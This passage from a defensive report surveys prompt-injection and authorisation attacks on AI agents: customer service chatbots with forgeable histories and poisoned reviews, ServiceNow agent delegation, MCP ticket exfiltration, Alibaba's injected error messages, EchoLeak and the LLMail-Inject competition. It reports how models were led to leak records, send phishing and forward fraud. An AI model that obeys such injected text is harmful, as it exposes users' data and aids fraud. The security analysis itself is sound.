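*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes many more failures to check identity or authority. The article covers a talk at the DEF CON 34 security conference by Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti. De Ceukelaire had tested customer service agents that work over chat, email and phone, and earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends without automated scanners.

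Many chatbots offer to email customers a transcript of their conversation. The email comes from the company, but the customer wrote much of the text. Most security teams would consider this a minor issue by itself. However, one chatbot also accepted messages by email without verifying the sender's address, which let De Ceukelaire make it send a phishing message to another person from the company's support address.

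The underlying fault was a missing authorisation check, although a better-trained model might have refused to write the message. Before sending anything, the software should have confirmed that the recipient was the person in the conversation. With that check, an outsider could have sent the phishing message only to themselves.

Other agents accepted an email's claimed sender as proof that the writer owned the account, and some then disclosed the owner's data to the attacker. Checking the sender didn't always prevent this, because the mail system might verify one address while the agent used a different address in the same message to find the account.

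Verification also varied between channels. A company's chat agent might limit guesses at a security code, while its automated phone line let callers start again. In one case, the researchers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number.

Some agents could not tell who had written earlier parts of a conversation. In one example, a support console displayed quoted text from a customer's email as if it were a previous message from staff. This let the customer write both the request for a $4,200 refund and a forged staff approval, which the agent accepted. A human reviewer might also miss the forgery, because the console shows the reviewer the same false history. In other examples, the reviewer and the agent received different versions of one email.

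Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not name the companies or say how many agents resisted, so their examples show what can go wrong but not how often. The bounties are evidence that companies accepted at least some of the findings as real. Many of the attacks would also have worked against older software or a careless employee, which suggests that companies gave agents access to accounts without first fixing their identity checks.

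### When a visitor can rewrite the conversation

The forged refund approval worked because the customer could invent part of the conversation. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) found a more direct way to do this in ready-made chatbot plugins for websites. They studied 17 plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in a web archive from August 2024. They checked 200 of those sites, and 125 had a working chatbot.

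Some plugins store the conversation history on a server, while others leave it in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new message. Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, relied on the browser's copy without checking whether the visitor had changed it, so a visitor could rewrite the chatbot's earlier messages. In seven of the eight, the visitor could also add messages with the system label, which marks them as written by the operator.

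This flaw lets outsiders control more of the input and gives some of their text the operator's authority. Website owners were unlikely to notice because the plugins' dashboards did not show the forged messages.

Kaya and colleagues measured the effect on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. When they simply asked the chatbots for their system prompts, 1% complied. Adding a forged message raised this to 55% or 56%, depending on the message's label. Most of the prompts they obtained were close to standard templates, so the leaks did little harm, but the test showed how much more control a visitor gained by forging the history.

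The researchers then tested 11 models in a simulated shop. In one attack, they tried to make the chatbot write computer code, which would let a stranger use the shop's paid model for free. In the other, they tried to make it post a malicious link in a Slack channel that the whole company could read. The table gives each attack's success rate over ten runs per model in each condition.

| Operator's instructions | Code, visitor's own message | Code, forged chatbot reply | Slack, visitor's own message | Slack, forged chatbot reply |
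|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No strict limits | 10% | 59% | 37% | 48% |
| Stay within assigned role | 0% | 38% | 38% | 67% |
| Stay within role and never write code | 0% | 15% | 37% | 71% |

Stricter instructions worked well against the coding request, especially when the visitor could not forge the conversation history. They did nothing to prevent the Slack message, which is the more serious attack because it reaches the company's employees through a tool they trust.

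The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The averages also combine very different results. When the Slack attack came in the visitor's own messages, it succeeded every time against three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but almost never against the other seven models.

Kaya and colleagues used a language model to add warnings to the tool's instructions, which reduced successful attacks by 40–75%. Ordinary code could do better here, because the shop meant the tool to report only two topics to one channel. The software could reject any other topic or channel, whatever the model requested.

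To protect the conversation history, the researchers recommend keeping it on a server or attaching a digital signature to each genuine message. Eurostar's chatbot used signatures, but its server checked only the latest one, so Donald could change earlier messages without detection. For signatures to work, the server must verify every message it passes to the model.

Kaya and colleagues reported the problem to the plugins' developers in October 2024. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the history to a server. The second most popular plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts it, because some customers' workflows depend on modifying messages. By the study's counts, the seven plugins without a fix were on about 5,700 websites in April 2025.

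### How a customer review reaches another customer

Protecting the conversation history stops visitors from rewriting it, but other outsiders may still be able to get text into the chatbot's input. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could build a chatbot's knowledge base by copying text from the website, and they did not separate the owner's product descriptions from customers' reviews. If someone put an injection in a review, the plugin could retrieve it when a different customer asked about the product.

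When the chatbot reads product reviews, the direct exposure becomes an indirect one. The person using the chatbot is now the potential victim, and the attacker is someone who wrote on the product page earlier. One review could influence the answers given to many customers, so the harm is no longer limited to the attacker's own conversation.

A reviewer writes less of the model's input than a customer chatting with the bot does, but the software may give the review more authority. Seven plugins inserted the copied website text as a system message. This is the same mistake as loading a stranger's instruction file into a coding agent as though the project's owner had written it.

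To see how often reviews reached real chatbots, Kaya and colleagues selected 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed reviews or comments on their product pages. The researchers asked each of those 36 shops' chatbots about existing reviews, and 13 (36%) gave specific details from them. The true number may be higher because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss other customers. The result shows that outsiders' text could reach the model, but it is not evidence that anyone had used a review to attack a chatbot.

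Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found the same weakness in a knowledge base that included a company's community forum. They posted a comment about a discount code that did not exist, and the agent later presented the code as company information, with a citation. The comment needed no instruction to the model, so a filter that looks for instructions would have missed it, but excluding forum comments from the knowledge base would have prevented this.

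If a shop does want its chatbot to discuss reviews, the software can keep them separate and give them to the model as tool results, the safest of the five methods Kaya and colleagues tested. They also built a program to find customer-written sections of web pages. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right sections with one false alarm, at about $0.05 per page. The developers of the two most popular plugins had not addressed the problem when the researchers published their paper.

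Some shopping assistants also read pages from other websites. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* summarises a July 2026 report by Rein Security about an unnamed retailer. Rein found that the assistant retrieved outside pages to compare products, and that its search field had weaker filtering than its chat box. The company also says its researchers ran code on the retailer's systems. The article gives no evidence of this, so the case is stronger support for filtering all inputs consistently than for any claim about how severe the damage was.

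### Help pages, orders and refunds

A customer service agent often needs access to private records, and the operator may connect it through an account that can read every customer's records. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes a 2025 demonstration in which the security company Zenity built a replica of a real company's agent and got it to disclose full customer records from a test database. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede found a similar problem in two workplace assistants already in use, which acted through accounts with more access than the people making the requests had.

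User-scoped permissions avoid this by limiting the agent to what the person it is serving may see or do. *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from Amazon's cloud computing company AWS, warns that an agent cannot identify the user on its own. Other software therefore has to identify the user and enforce the limits, which still apply if an injection succeeds. AWS sells a product for this, but a company can apply the same principle without it.

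Suppose a shop starts with a chatbot that answers questions from the shop's help pages. The chatbot doesn't need to know who the customer is. The shop's search software should return only public pages that its staff wrote. A customer who takes over this chatbot can get strange answers and run up the shop's model bill.

The shop then lets the chatbot look up orders. A customer logs in, and the login system issues a signed token that identifies them as customer *c*. When the customer asks about a delivery, the model supplies an order number, *o*. The lookup software takes *c* from the token and returns the order only if

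owner(*o*) = *c*

The customer may impersonate someone else and get the model to request that person's order, but the software will return nothing. If the software instead used an email address supplied by the model without checking it, the shop would have the same problem as Meta. The transcript feature needs a similar check, so that it sends transcripts only to the address on the customer's account.

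Refunds need the ownership check and some limits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives sample rules that allow refunds below $500 and forbid them more than 90 days after an order. For a refund of *r* dollars, the shop could require all of the following:

- owner(*o*) = *c*
- *r* ≤ paid(*o*) − refunded(*o*)
- *r* < 500
- age(*o*) ≤ 90 days

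The second condition keeps total refunds from exceeding what the customer paid, even if the customer asks repeatedly. If the shop enforced only the $500 limit, three $400 refunds on a $450 order would cost it $1,200. With the second condition, the payment software would approve the first $400 refund and reject the next request because only $50 remained.

The model can propose *r*, but the payment software should get the other values from the token and the shop's records. AWS's sample rule takes the order date from the refund tool's inputs, and AWS acknowledges that the model supplies such inputs. If the model also supplied the date, a customer could manipulate it into giving a more recent one, and the software would correctly apply the rule to a false date.

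The shop should also return the money to the original payment method, so that someone who gets into a customer's account can't redirect it. An employee could approve refunds of $500 or more in a system that customers can't write to. The agent would then have no reason to treat text in the conversation as an approval. If the chatbot opens a ticket for that employee, the ticket should mark which words came from the customer, because a staff agent with wider access may read it later.

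These checks can't detect whether a customer is lying about a broken product, but the shop can require the customer to return the product before it pays a refund.

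## Automation with internal access: support tickets and service responses

An employee may ask an AI agent to summarise a support ticket days after it was submitted. The ticket's author can't start the agent, unlike the stranger who opened an issue in Cline's repository. But the agent usually works with the employee's permissions, and the author may have almost none.

The delay is only a modest obstacle for an attacker. Help desk staff read tickets as part of their job, so someone will probably open this one. If the first attempt fails, the attacker can file another ticket. The employee may not notice the injection before asking the agent for a summary, because people often use summaries to avoid reading the whole ticket. The attacker can also read replies on their own ticket, including any private data the agent writes there.

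### From a ticket to a more powerful agent

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to run help desks and keep internal records. Agents in its AI product, Now Assist, can hand tasks to each other. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described how someone could exploit this feature by injecting text through a ticket. A harmless agent reads the text and then hands a task to a more powerful agent. AppOmni called this second-order prompt injection.

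AppOmni's Aaron Costello tested this with two ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent categorised tickets and could read and summarise them. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and change tickets and similar records. Costello then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

This user filed a ticket with an injection in its description. When the administrator had the categorising agent process the ticket, Now Assist brought in the Record Management agent. That agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

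A background component, the Orchestrator, finds a suitable agent for each task. It could find the Record Management agent because ServiceNow's default settings met three conditions:

- **The model supported agent discovery.** Both of the models that customers could choose as their default did.
- **The agents were on the same team.** Now Assist groups agents automatically when someone deploys them to the same channel.
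- **The agents were discoverable.** Now Assist marks them this way when someone publishes them.

AppOmni says these defaults allow the attack only if the agents' tools can act without a person's approval. Costello said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that organisations that weren't closely examining their settings were "likely already at risk". AppOmni gives no figure for how many let powerful tools run unsupervised. The company also had a product to sell, since AppOmni (2025) announced a monitoring service for Now Assist agents on 19 November.

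A reviewer who looked only at the categorising agent would have missed most of the danger. If *T*(*a*) is the set of tools that agent *a* holds and *R*(*a*) is the set of agents it can recruit, an injection that reaches *a* may be able to use any tool in

*T*(*a*) ∪ ⋃<sub>*b* ∈ *R*(*a*)</sub> *T*(*b*)

In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outsider. AppOmni recommends smaller teams, each with only the agents needed for its task, which makes *R*(*a*) smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that the way agents delegate to each other can limit a weakness or amplify it.

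ServiceNow's injection protection was on throughout Costello's tests and may have detected the injection without blocking it. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, the detector logs suspected injections by default and blocks them only if an administrator sets it to. AppOmni doesn't say which setting Costello used. ServiceNow also warns that the detector may miss some attempts.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

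By default, a Now Assist agent runs with the permissions of the person who started it. ServiceNow calls this the "dynamic user" setting, and *Implement access control in AI agents* still listed it as the default in September 2026. The setting prevents employees from using an agent to exceed their own permissions. It doesn't protect them from a ticket's author, who can do more through the agent when a more senior employee uses it to read the ticket.

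ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified the settings in its documentation. ServiceNow's position is partly fair, because each step used a feature as designed and customers could change the settings. But the administrator never approved copying a restricted ticket, and AppOmni says people often put agents on the same team without realising it.

ServiceNow has since added a stronger limit. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains that role masking arrived in December 2025 as a required part of setting up an agent. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* defines it as an intersection, so that an agent gets only the roles that its user holds and that an administrator has approved for the agent:

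roles(agent) = roles(reader) ∩ approved

If the approved roles cover only work on tickets, an injection can't make the agent appoint a new administrator. This limit might not have stopped Costello's main demonstration, though, because copying text between tickets requires only permission to read and edit them.

The rule that David C cites, under which a model's privileges drop to the level of the party whose text it is processing, would give a different intersection:

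roles(agent) = roles(reader) ∩ roles(author)

The agent couldn't read other people's tickets because the ticket's author couldn't. This also prevented it from searching those tickets for a solution to the author's problem, which an employee might reasonably want it to do.

New ServiceNow installations also won't run an agent until an administrator has specified who may start it. This wouldn't have helped either, because Costello's administrator was allowed to start the agent. ServiceNow's documentation warns that customers commonly confuse the rules about who may start an agent with limits on what it may do.

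AppOmni's advice to supervise powerful tools would have been more useful here. An administrator who had asked only for help with one ticket would have seen a request to copy text from another and had good reason to refuse it.

### A separate identity flaw

AppOmni found another serious problem in ServiceNow's AI products in October 2025, and the two are easy to confuse. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), a vulnerability record written by ServiceNow, describes a flaw that let someone without an account impersonate a user and do anything that user could do. ServiceNow rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

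AppOmni traced the flaw to how outside chat services connected to ServiceNow. The affected connections used the same secret for every customer and accepted an email address as proof of identity. An attacker could pose as an administrator and give an agent instructions directly. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have followed them, because the software identified the sender as an administrator.

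AppOmni reported the impersonation flaw on 23 October, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix. The October patch did not fix the ticket attack, which the same article also covers.

Both demonstrations used a Record Management agent. ServiceNow removed the ready-made version after AppOmni reported the impersonation flaw, but a customer can still give another agent similar tools.

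### Customer tickets in Supabase and Jira

Two other demonstrations in 2025 began with tickets from people outside the organisation. Both used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to data and tools.

Security researchers at General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a support system that kept its tickets in a Supabase database (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). A developer asked the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest tickets. One ticket contained an injection that made the agent read a private table of access tokens and add the table's contents to the ticket as a new message.

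The agent could read the private table because it connected with the *service_role* credential, which is exempt by design from row-level security, the rules that determine which rows of a table each user may see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP does not bypass these rules, but acknowledges that the connection in the demonstration had higher privileges.

*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrates a similar attack on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's software for handling support requests. The researchers, from the security company Cato Networks, acted as an outside customer and submitted a ticket containing a prompt injection. A support engineer processed the ticket with Claude, connected through Atlassian's MCP server. The injection led Claude to collect internal data and write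 it into the ticket, although the customer had no access to the MCP server.

| | ServiceNow | Supabase | Jira Service Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the ticket | User with few permissions | Customer | Customer |
| Who started the run | Administrator | Developer | Support engineer |
| What authority the agent had | The administrator's roles | A credential exempt from row-level security | The engineer's permissions |
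| How data got out | The writer's ticket | A new message in the ticket | The ticket |
| Main remedies | Supervised tools, separate teams, role masking | Read-only access, no production data | Minimal access, human approval of changes |

All three attacks were demonstrations. Supabase said in September 2025 that there had been no reported leak of a customer's data through MCP, and neither AppOmni nor Cato describes an attack on a real organisation. Cato found many public Jira support portals through a web search, which shows that outsiders can submit tickets but not that employees use an agent to read them.

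In each case, the attacker got the data back through the ticket, so blocking the agent's internet access would not have stopped the leak.

Read-only access would have blocked that route in the Supabase case. Supabase's documentation already recommended it, and a developer who only wants to list tickets loses nothing by using it. But a support engineer may want an agent to reply to customers, which read-only access would prevent. Cato suggests a rule that blocks or flags attempts to create or edit records, which its own product can enforce. Flagging still allows replies, but a person then has to notice when a draft contains another customer's data.

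Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients "a customer-elected action" and advises customers to give agents as little access as possible and require approval before any change. This leaves customers to decide how much access a support agent needs. An agent answering one person's ticket usually doesn't need access to every internal project, and narrower access would limit what could leak even if an engineer approved a reply too quickly.

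Supabase still considers prompt injection its main concern with read-only access, because the agent can reveal anything it can read. Willison notes that most attacks of this kind rely on a user having connected several tools. For example, if the developer's agent could also send email, an attacker could still use it to email out data from a read-only database.

Supabase tried adding warnings to query results and using a model to detect dangerous content. Both reduced the risk but did not remove it. The company recommends approving each tool call by hand, but expects people to tire of this. It concluded that developers should never connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of a working application. Using test data would have protected the access tokens in the demonstration, but the developer could not have asked about real tickets. Supabase acknowledges that many people who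 build apps with AI work directly on their production database, so following this advice would require them to work differently.

Waizel and colleagues also sketch a longer attack that they did not demonstrate. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and submits a feature request containing an injection. When a product manager uses an agent to answer the request, the agent adds a comment with a malicious link to every open Jira issue. Employees who later open those issues see what appears to be an internal comment, with nothing in its wording to show that an outsider wrote it. The account that posted the comment doesn't identify the writer either, as with the Discord bot that filed its users' requests on GitHub.

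### When a chosen service sends the instructions

An agent can also receive unauthorised instructions from a service that its user chose. In late November 2026, a developer had an agent look up storage, databases and billing records through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* that after about an hour, on the night before 1 December, several Alibaba services began returning a long error message written for the agent.

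According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the message requested the developer's login name, email address for code changes and public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, instructions and tools. The developer's queries needed none of this information. According to Cornelißen, the message contained a threat to reject the agent's requests and an offer to unlock further ones if the agent complied.

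Unlike the ticket attacks, this reached a real user. But the developer supplied none of the information, and there is no public evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

The developer ran several checks to trace the message. The message also appeared in a separate program that verified the server's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. It appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but Alibaba Cloud acknowledged on 2 December that it had sent such messages, which removed most of the doubt.

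The company described them as a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by the agent's frequent requests. It said it would use the information only for security and promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. Its explanation is incomplete, because the developer could trigger the message with a single request. The earlier hour of heavy use may have left a flag on the account or computer, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

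Alibaba Cloud was entitled to refuse the requests, slow them down or ask the customer to verify the account, but that didn't give it authority to tell the customer's agent to collect information from the customer's computer. The valid certificate was good evidence of who sent the message, but not of what the sender was allowed to ask the agent to do.

This case is difficult for the definition by Siu and colleagues, which depends on whether the source is authenticated and on the user's objective. If the certificate makes Alibaba Cloud an authenticated source, the message isn't an injection. Sending the information might also have served the developer's immediate objective by restoring access to the billing records. Asking whether anyone with authority approved the instruction gives a clearer answer. A developer who asks for billing records would presumably accept an instruction to wait 30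 seconds and try again, but not one to send the agent's private instructions to the service.

A chosen source can benefit from an agent's access without receiving any private data. In Wang and colleagues' study of sellers' product text, the injected text told the assistant to promote the product using what it knew about the user. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six models acted as users in three simulated environments. Compared with neutral text, the injected text made the simulated users more likely to approve the seller's product in all 18 combinations of user model and environment, with average increases of 34 to 77 percentage points depending on the environment. Real people may be harder or easier to persuade, but the assistant still used private information on behalf of a seller who never saw it.

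Ordinary software could have stopped the Alibaba message more easily than it could stop a persuasive product description. A request for billing records should return records or a short error, so a program could discard everything except the expected fields before the model reads the response. The developer or the maker of the agent would have to provide this program, because Alibaba Cloud supplied the command-line tool as well as the message.

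## Email assistants: one outside message among many

Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, so an assistant that reads a mailbox is exposed to a very large number of outsiders. Each supplies only a tiny part of the mailbox, but the assistant never reads the whole mailbox at once, so a single message can make up much of what the model reads in a particular run.

### From the mailbox to the model's input

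A stored message can't influence the assistant until software puts it in the model's input. This happens when the user asks for a summary of that message or of all new mail. It can also happen through retrieval, in which software searches stored messages and files and passes the model only those most relevant to the user's question.

Suppose a mailbox holds 20,000 messages with an average of 150 words, and an outsider sends one message of 300 words. The outsider has written about 0.01% of the stored text. In a given run, however, the outsider's share of the input is

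*o* / (*r* + *p*)

where *o* is the number of retrieved words that the outsider wrote, *r* is the total number of retrieved words, and *p* is the length of the operator's instructions and the user's request. The table assumes that *p* is 200 words.

| What the user asks for | What the software retrieves | Outsider's share |
|---|---|---:|
| A summary of 30 new messages | The outsider's message and 29 others | 6% |
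| An answer to a question | The outsider's message and 4 others | 27% |
| A summary of the outsider's message | That message alone | 60% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the mailbox, so years of trusted correspondence don't reduce the effect of an outside message once the software has retrieved it.

The sender usually can't choose when the assistant reads their message. A summary of new mail will include any recent message, but a sender who wants to influence the answer to a question has to guess what the user will ask about. If the assistant processes every message on arrival, the sender can start a run at any time by sending an email, just as a stranger can start one with a public issue labeller by opening an issue.

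A mailbox is also an attractive target. Fowler warns in *Agentic Email* that giving an agent access to an email account immediately creates what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to communicate with the outside world. Many services also reset passwords by email, so an attacker who controls the assistant might be able to take over the user's other accounts.

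### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Security found a flaw that combined all three in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their organisation's email and files. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak and published it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

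The attack needed only one email from someone with no account at the organisation, as Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak*. The information moved in four steps:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing an injection, which got past Microsoft's injection detector.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and the software retrieved the email alongside internal files.
3. The injection led the model to put internal data into a web address in its reply, and Microsoft's filter for outside links missed it.
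4. The employee's browser requested that address automatically, which carried the data out.

Reports described the attack as requiring no user interaction, which Information Security Buzz explains as no clicks and no downloads. The employee didn't have to open the email either, but did have to use Copilot, because the email had no effect until a question caused the software to retrieve it. The outsider had to wait for such a question, although an employee who used Copilot regularly might well have asked one eventually.

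Aim calls this kind of weakness an "LLM scope violation", which SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) explains as manipulating a model into leaking information beyond its intended context. As in the ServiceNow demonstration, ordinary permissions offered no protection, because Copilot followed the outsider's instruction using the employee's access.

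Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw left a widely used product open to outsiders, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in a real attack, and no public evidence contradicts this.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen other products. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, he later described a similar flaw in the email app Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one outside email could make the assistant send content from dozens of other messages to an attacker's Google Form. Some of those messages contained financial, legal and medical information. The app loaded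 images only from permitted sites, but these included the Google domain that hosts forms. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

Blocking automatic web requests would have interrupted both attacks at the last step. It is less useful for an assistant that can send email, because the operator has deliberately given that assistant another way to send data out.

### The LLMail-Inject competition

EchoLeak shows that a complete attack was possible, but not how many attempts an attacker would need. A competition run mainly by Microsoft researchers gives some idea, at least for older models. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send an email that its user had not requested (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025).

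The competition had four levels, which varied how the attacker's message reached the model.

| Level | User's request | Emails in the input | Attacker's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise recent mail | 2 | Always included, at the end |
| 2 | Summarise recent mail | 10 | Always included, in the middle |
| 3 | Answer a question about a project | 10 most relevant | Included only if retrieved |
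| 4 | Answer a question about a budget | 10 most relevant | Included only if retrieved |

At level 4, the attacker also had to make the assistant send out a confidential figure from another email.

The participants were adaptive attackers who knew which defence they faced, learned which steps of each attempt had worked, and could try again without penalty. They couldn't see the assistant's replies, but they received much more feedback than someone emailing a stranger would.

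The organisers tested four defences separately and then together. A text classifier checked the emails' wording for signs of injection. Spotlighting marked the emails as data and told the model not to follow instructions in them. TaskTracker compared the model's internal activations before and after it read the emails to detect a shift away from the user's task. The last defence was an LLM judge, a language model instructed to flag injections.

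The table shows the percentage of teams that eventually beat each defence at level 4 with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The last column covers the whole first phase and gives the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
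| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All together | 17% | not reported |

The averages exclude teams that never succeeded and hide enormous variation between teams. Still, the ranking stayed the same when the organisers reran the detectors on first-phase emails that had triggered the sending tool. The judge caught 99.4% of them and the original text classifier caught 60.4%, and neither raised a false alarm on the competition's harmless emails. The classifier probably missed attacks because many of them read like ordinary work email, which is also full of instructions. The judge costs considerably more to run.

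Of about 371,000 first-phase submissions, roughly 3,000 (fewer than 1%) succeeded completely, which meant escaping detection and making the assistant send the right content to the right address. Another 21,400 did everything except escape detection, so the detectors stopped about 88% of the submissions that would otherwise have worked. Evading a detector seemed to make an attack weaker. The assistant tried to send an email in response to 19% of the submissions that the detectors caught, but only 4% of those they missed.

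Retrieval was a small obstacle by comparison, and the software retrieved the attacker's email in about 362,000 cases. This is weak evidence about real mailboxes, because two of the levels always included the attacker's email, and at the other two the organisers told participants how retrieval worked and what the user would ask about.

The competition also provides some evidence about the effect of the attacker's share of the input. If all the emails were the same length, the attacker would have written half of the email text at level 1 and a tenth at level 2. Yet teams attacking GPT-4o-mini had the least success at level 1. This counts against the idea that a larger share always makes an attack easier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of share. The organisers also changed the position of the attacker's email and the length of the input, and teams could use what they learned at one level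 on another.

In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and used only the first two levels. No submission beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. Because the organisers had made several improvements at once, they couldn't tell which ones mattered most.

GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, the two models in the competition, are now very old. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed collected attacks on later models, 58% of them triggered the tool on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. These rates aren't comparable with the 1% above, because attacks in the replays didn't also have to evade a detector.

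The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the competition. Without any revision after failures, 10 (2%) worked on GPT-5.2 and 90 (18%) on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Even a 2% success rate is a concern for an assistant that reads every incoming message. If each email had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

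### An invoice fraud with a second audience

In May 2026, prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims, according to Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026). Attempts are far more common. In late November, Touil's *Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft says its Defender security product caught almost 10,000 email injection attempts in four weeks. That figure doesn't include messages Defender missed, or tell us whether any assistant followed one. Defender now quarantines the messages it catches, which should keep them out of the mail an assistant searches.

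*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the best-documented campaign, which the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails demanded that financial controllers pay invoices for about $88,000. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the target's own company, included a made-up email conversation, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. These are ordinary invoice fraud tactics, but the emails also contained an instruction, visible only to software, for an email agent to forward the message and its invoice to an accounts payable address at the target company.

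The instruction required much less of the agent than EchoLeak did. The agent could have followed it without revealing a secret, making a payment or writing to anyone outside the company, so a rule against sending data to outsiders would not have stopped the attack. Forwarding the message could also have made the fraud more convincing, because the accounts payable team would have received the invoice from the financial controller's real mailbox and any check on the sender would have passed.

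There is no report that any agent complied. Sublime tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and others recognised the injection and recommended reporting the message. Trent doesn't describe any of them forwarding the message. The campaign is good evidence that criminals now consider email agents worth targeting, but no evidence that the method works.

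An assistant that can only write summaries could still help a fraudster. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports an example from the security company Barracuda in which an invoice email contained instructions for the assistant to add a false "priority action" to its summary, asking for a supplier's payment details to be changed. The employee would then have read the fraudster's request in the assistant's words. Attackers' links similarly ended up in the email summaries in LongPIBench.

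Such reports are hard to add up because they use terms differently. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an injection "direct" if it tries to make an agent act and "indirect" if it tries to fool a security filter. Both are indirect by the more common definitions. A count that combines the two will overstate how often criminals target assistants.

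### What a sender check can establish

An obvious defence against harmful text from outsiders is to check who sent each message. Mail systems already do this partly through the SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards, which let the receiving server check whether the domain in the sender's address, such as a company's, authorised the message. This helps against a stranger who types an executive's name into the "From" field. In the October campaign, Sublime also treated financial requests from first-time senders as a warning sign.

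These checks authenticate a domain but can't establish who was using the account. Australia's cyber security agency, cited in Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, notes that payment fraudsters either impersonate a real account or break into one. If they break in, their messages come from the actual account of the supplier or colleague they claim to be. Sublime Security adds that they may find a real invoice there and use it in the fraud.

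Barracuda analysed an email containing a prompt injection whose "From" and "To" fields held the same address, so it looked like a note the user had sent to themselves. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score. Mascellino says these features helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation. An assistant that trusts internal mail can be wrong for similar reasons.

Even when an email comes from the real owner of a genuine account, someone else may have written part of it. If a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the sender check correctly identifies the colleague, but the message still contains the stranger's words. A fraudster can also invent the forwarded part. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) found more than a million scam emails requesting nearly $50,000 from accounts payable staff, with a made-up exchange between the target company's chief executive and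 ServiceNow. The fraud was aimed at people, but an assistant summarising one of these emails would read the same made-up exchange.

*Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint changed an AI summary of an email thread by adding forged content to the thread. The forged content included no hidden text and nothing that looked like a command, so a filter that removes hidden text or looks for instructions would have missed it. The weakness resembles the one in the customer service console that displayed a customer's quoted text as an earlier message from staff.

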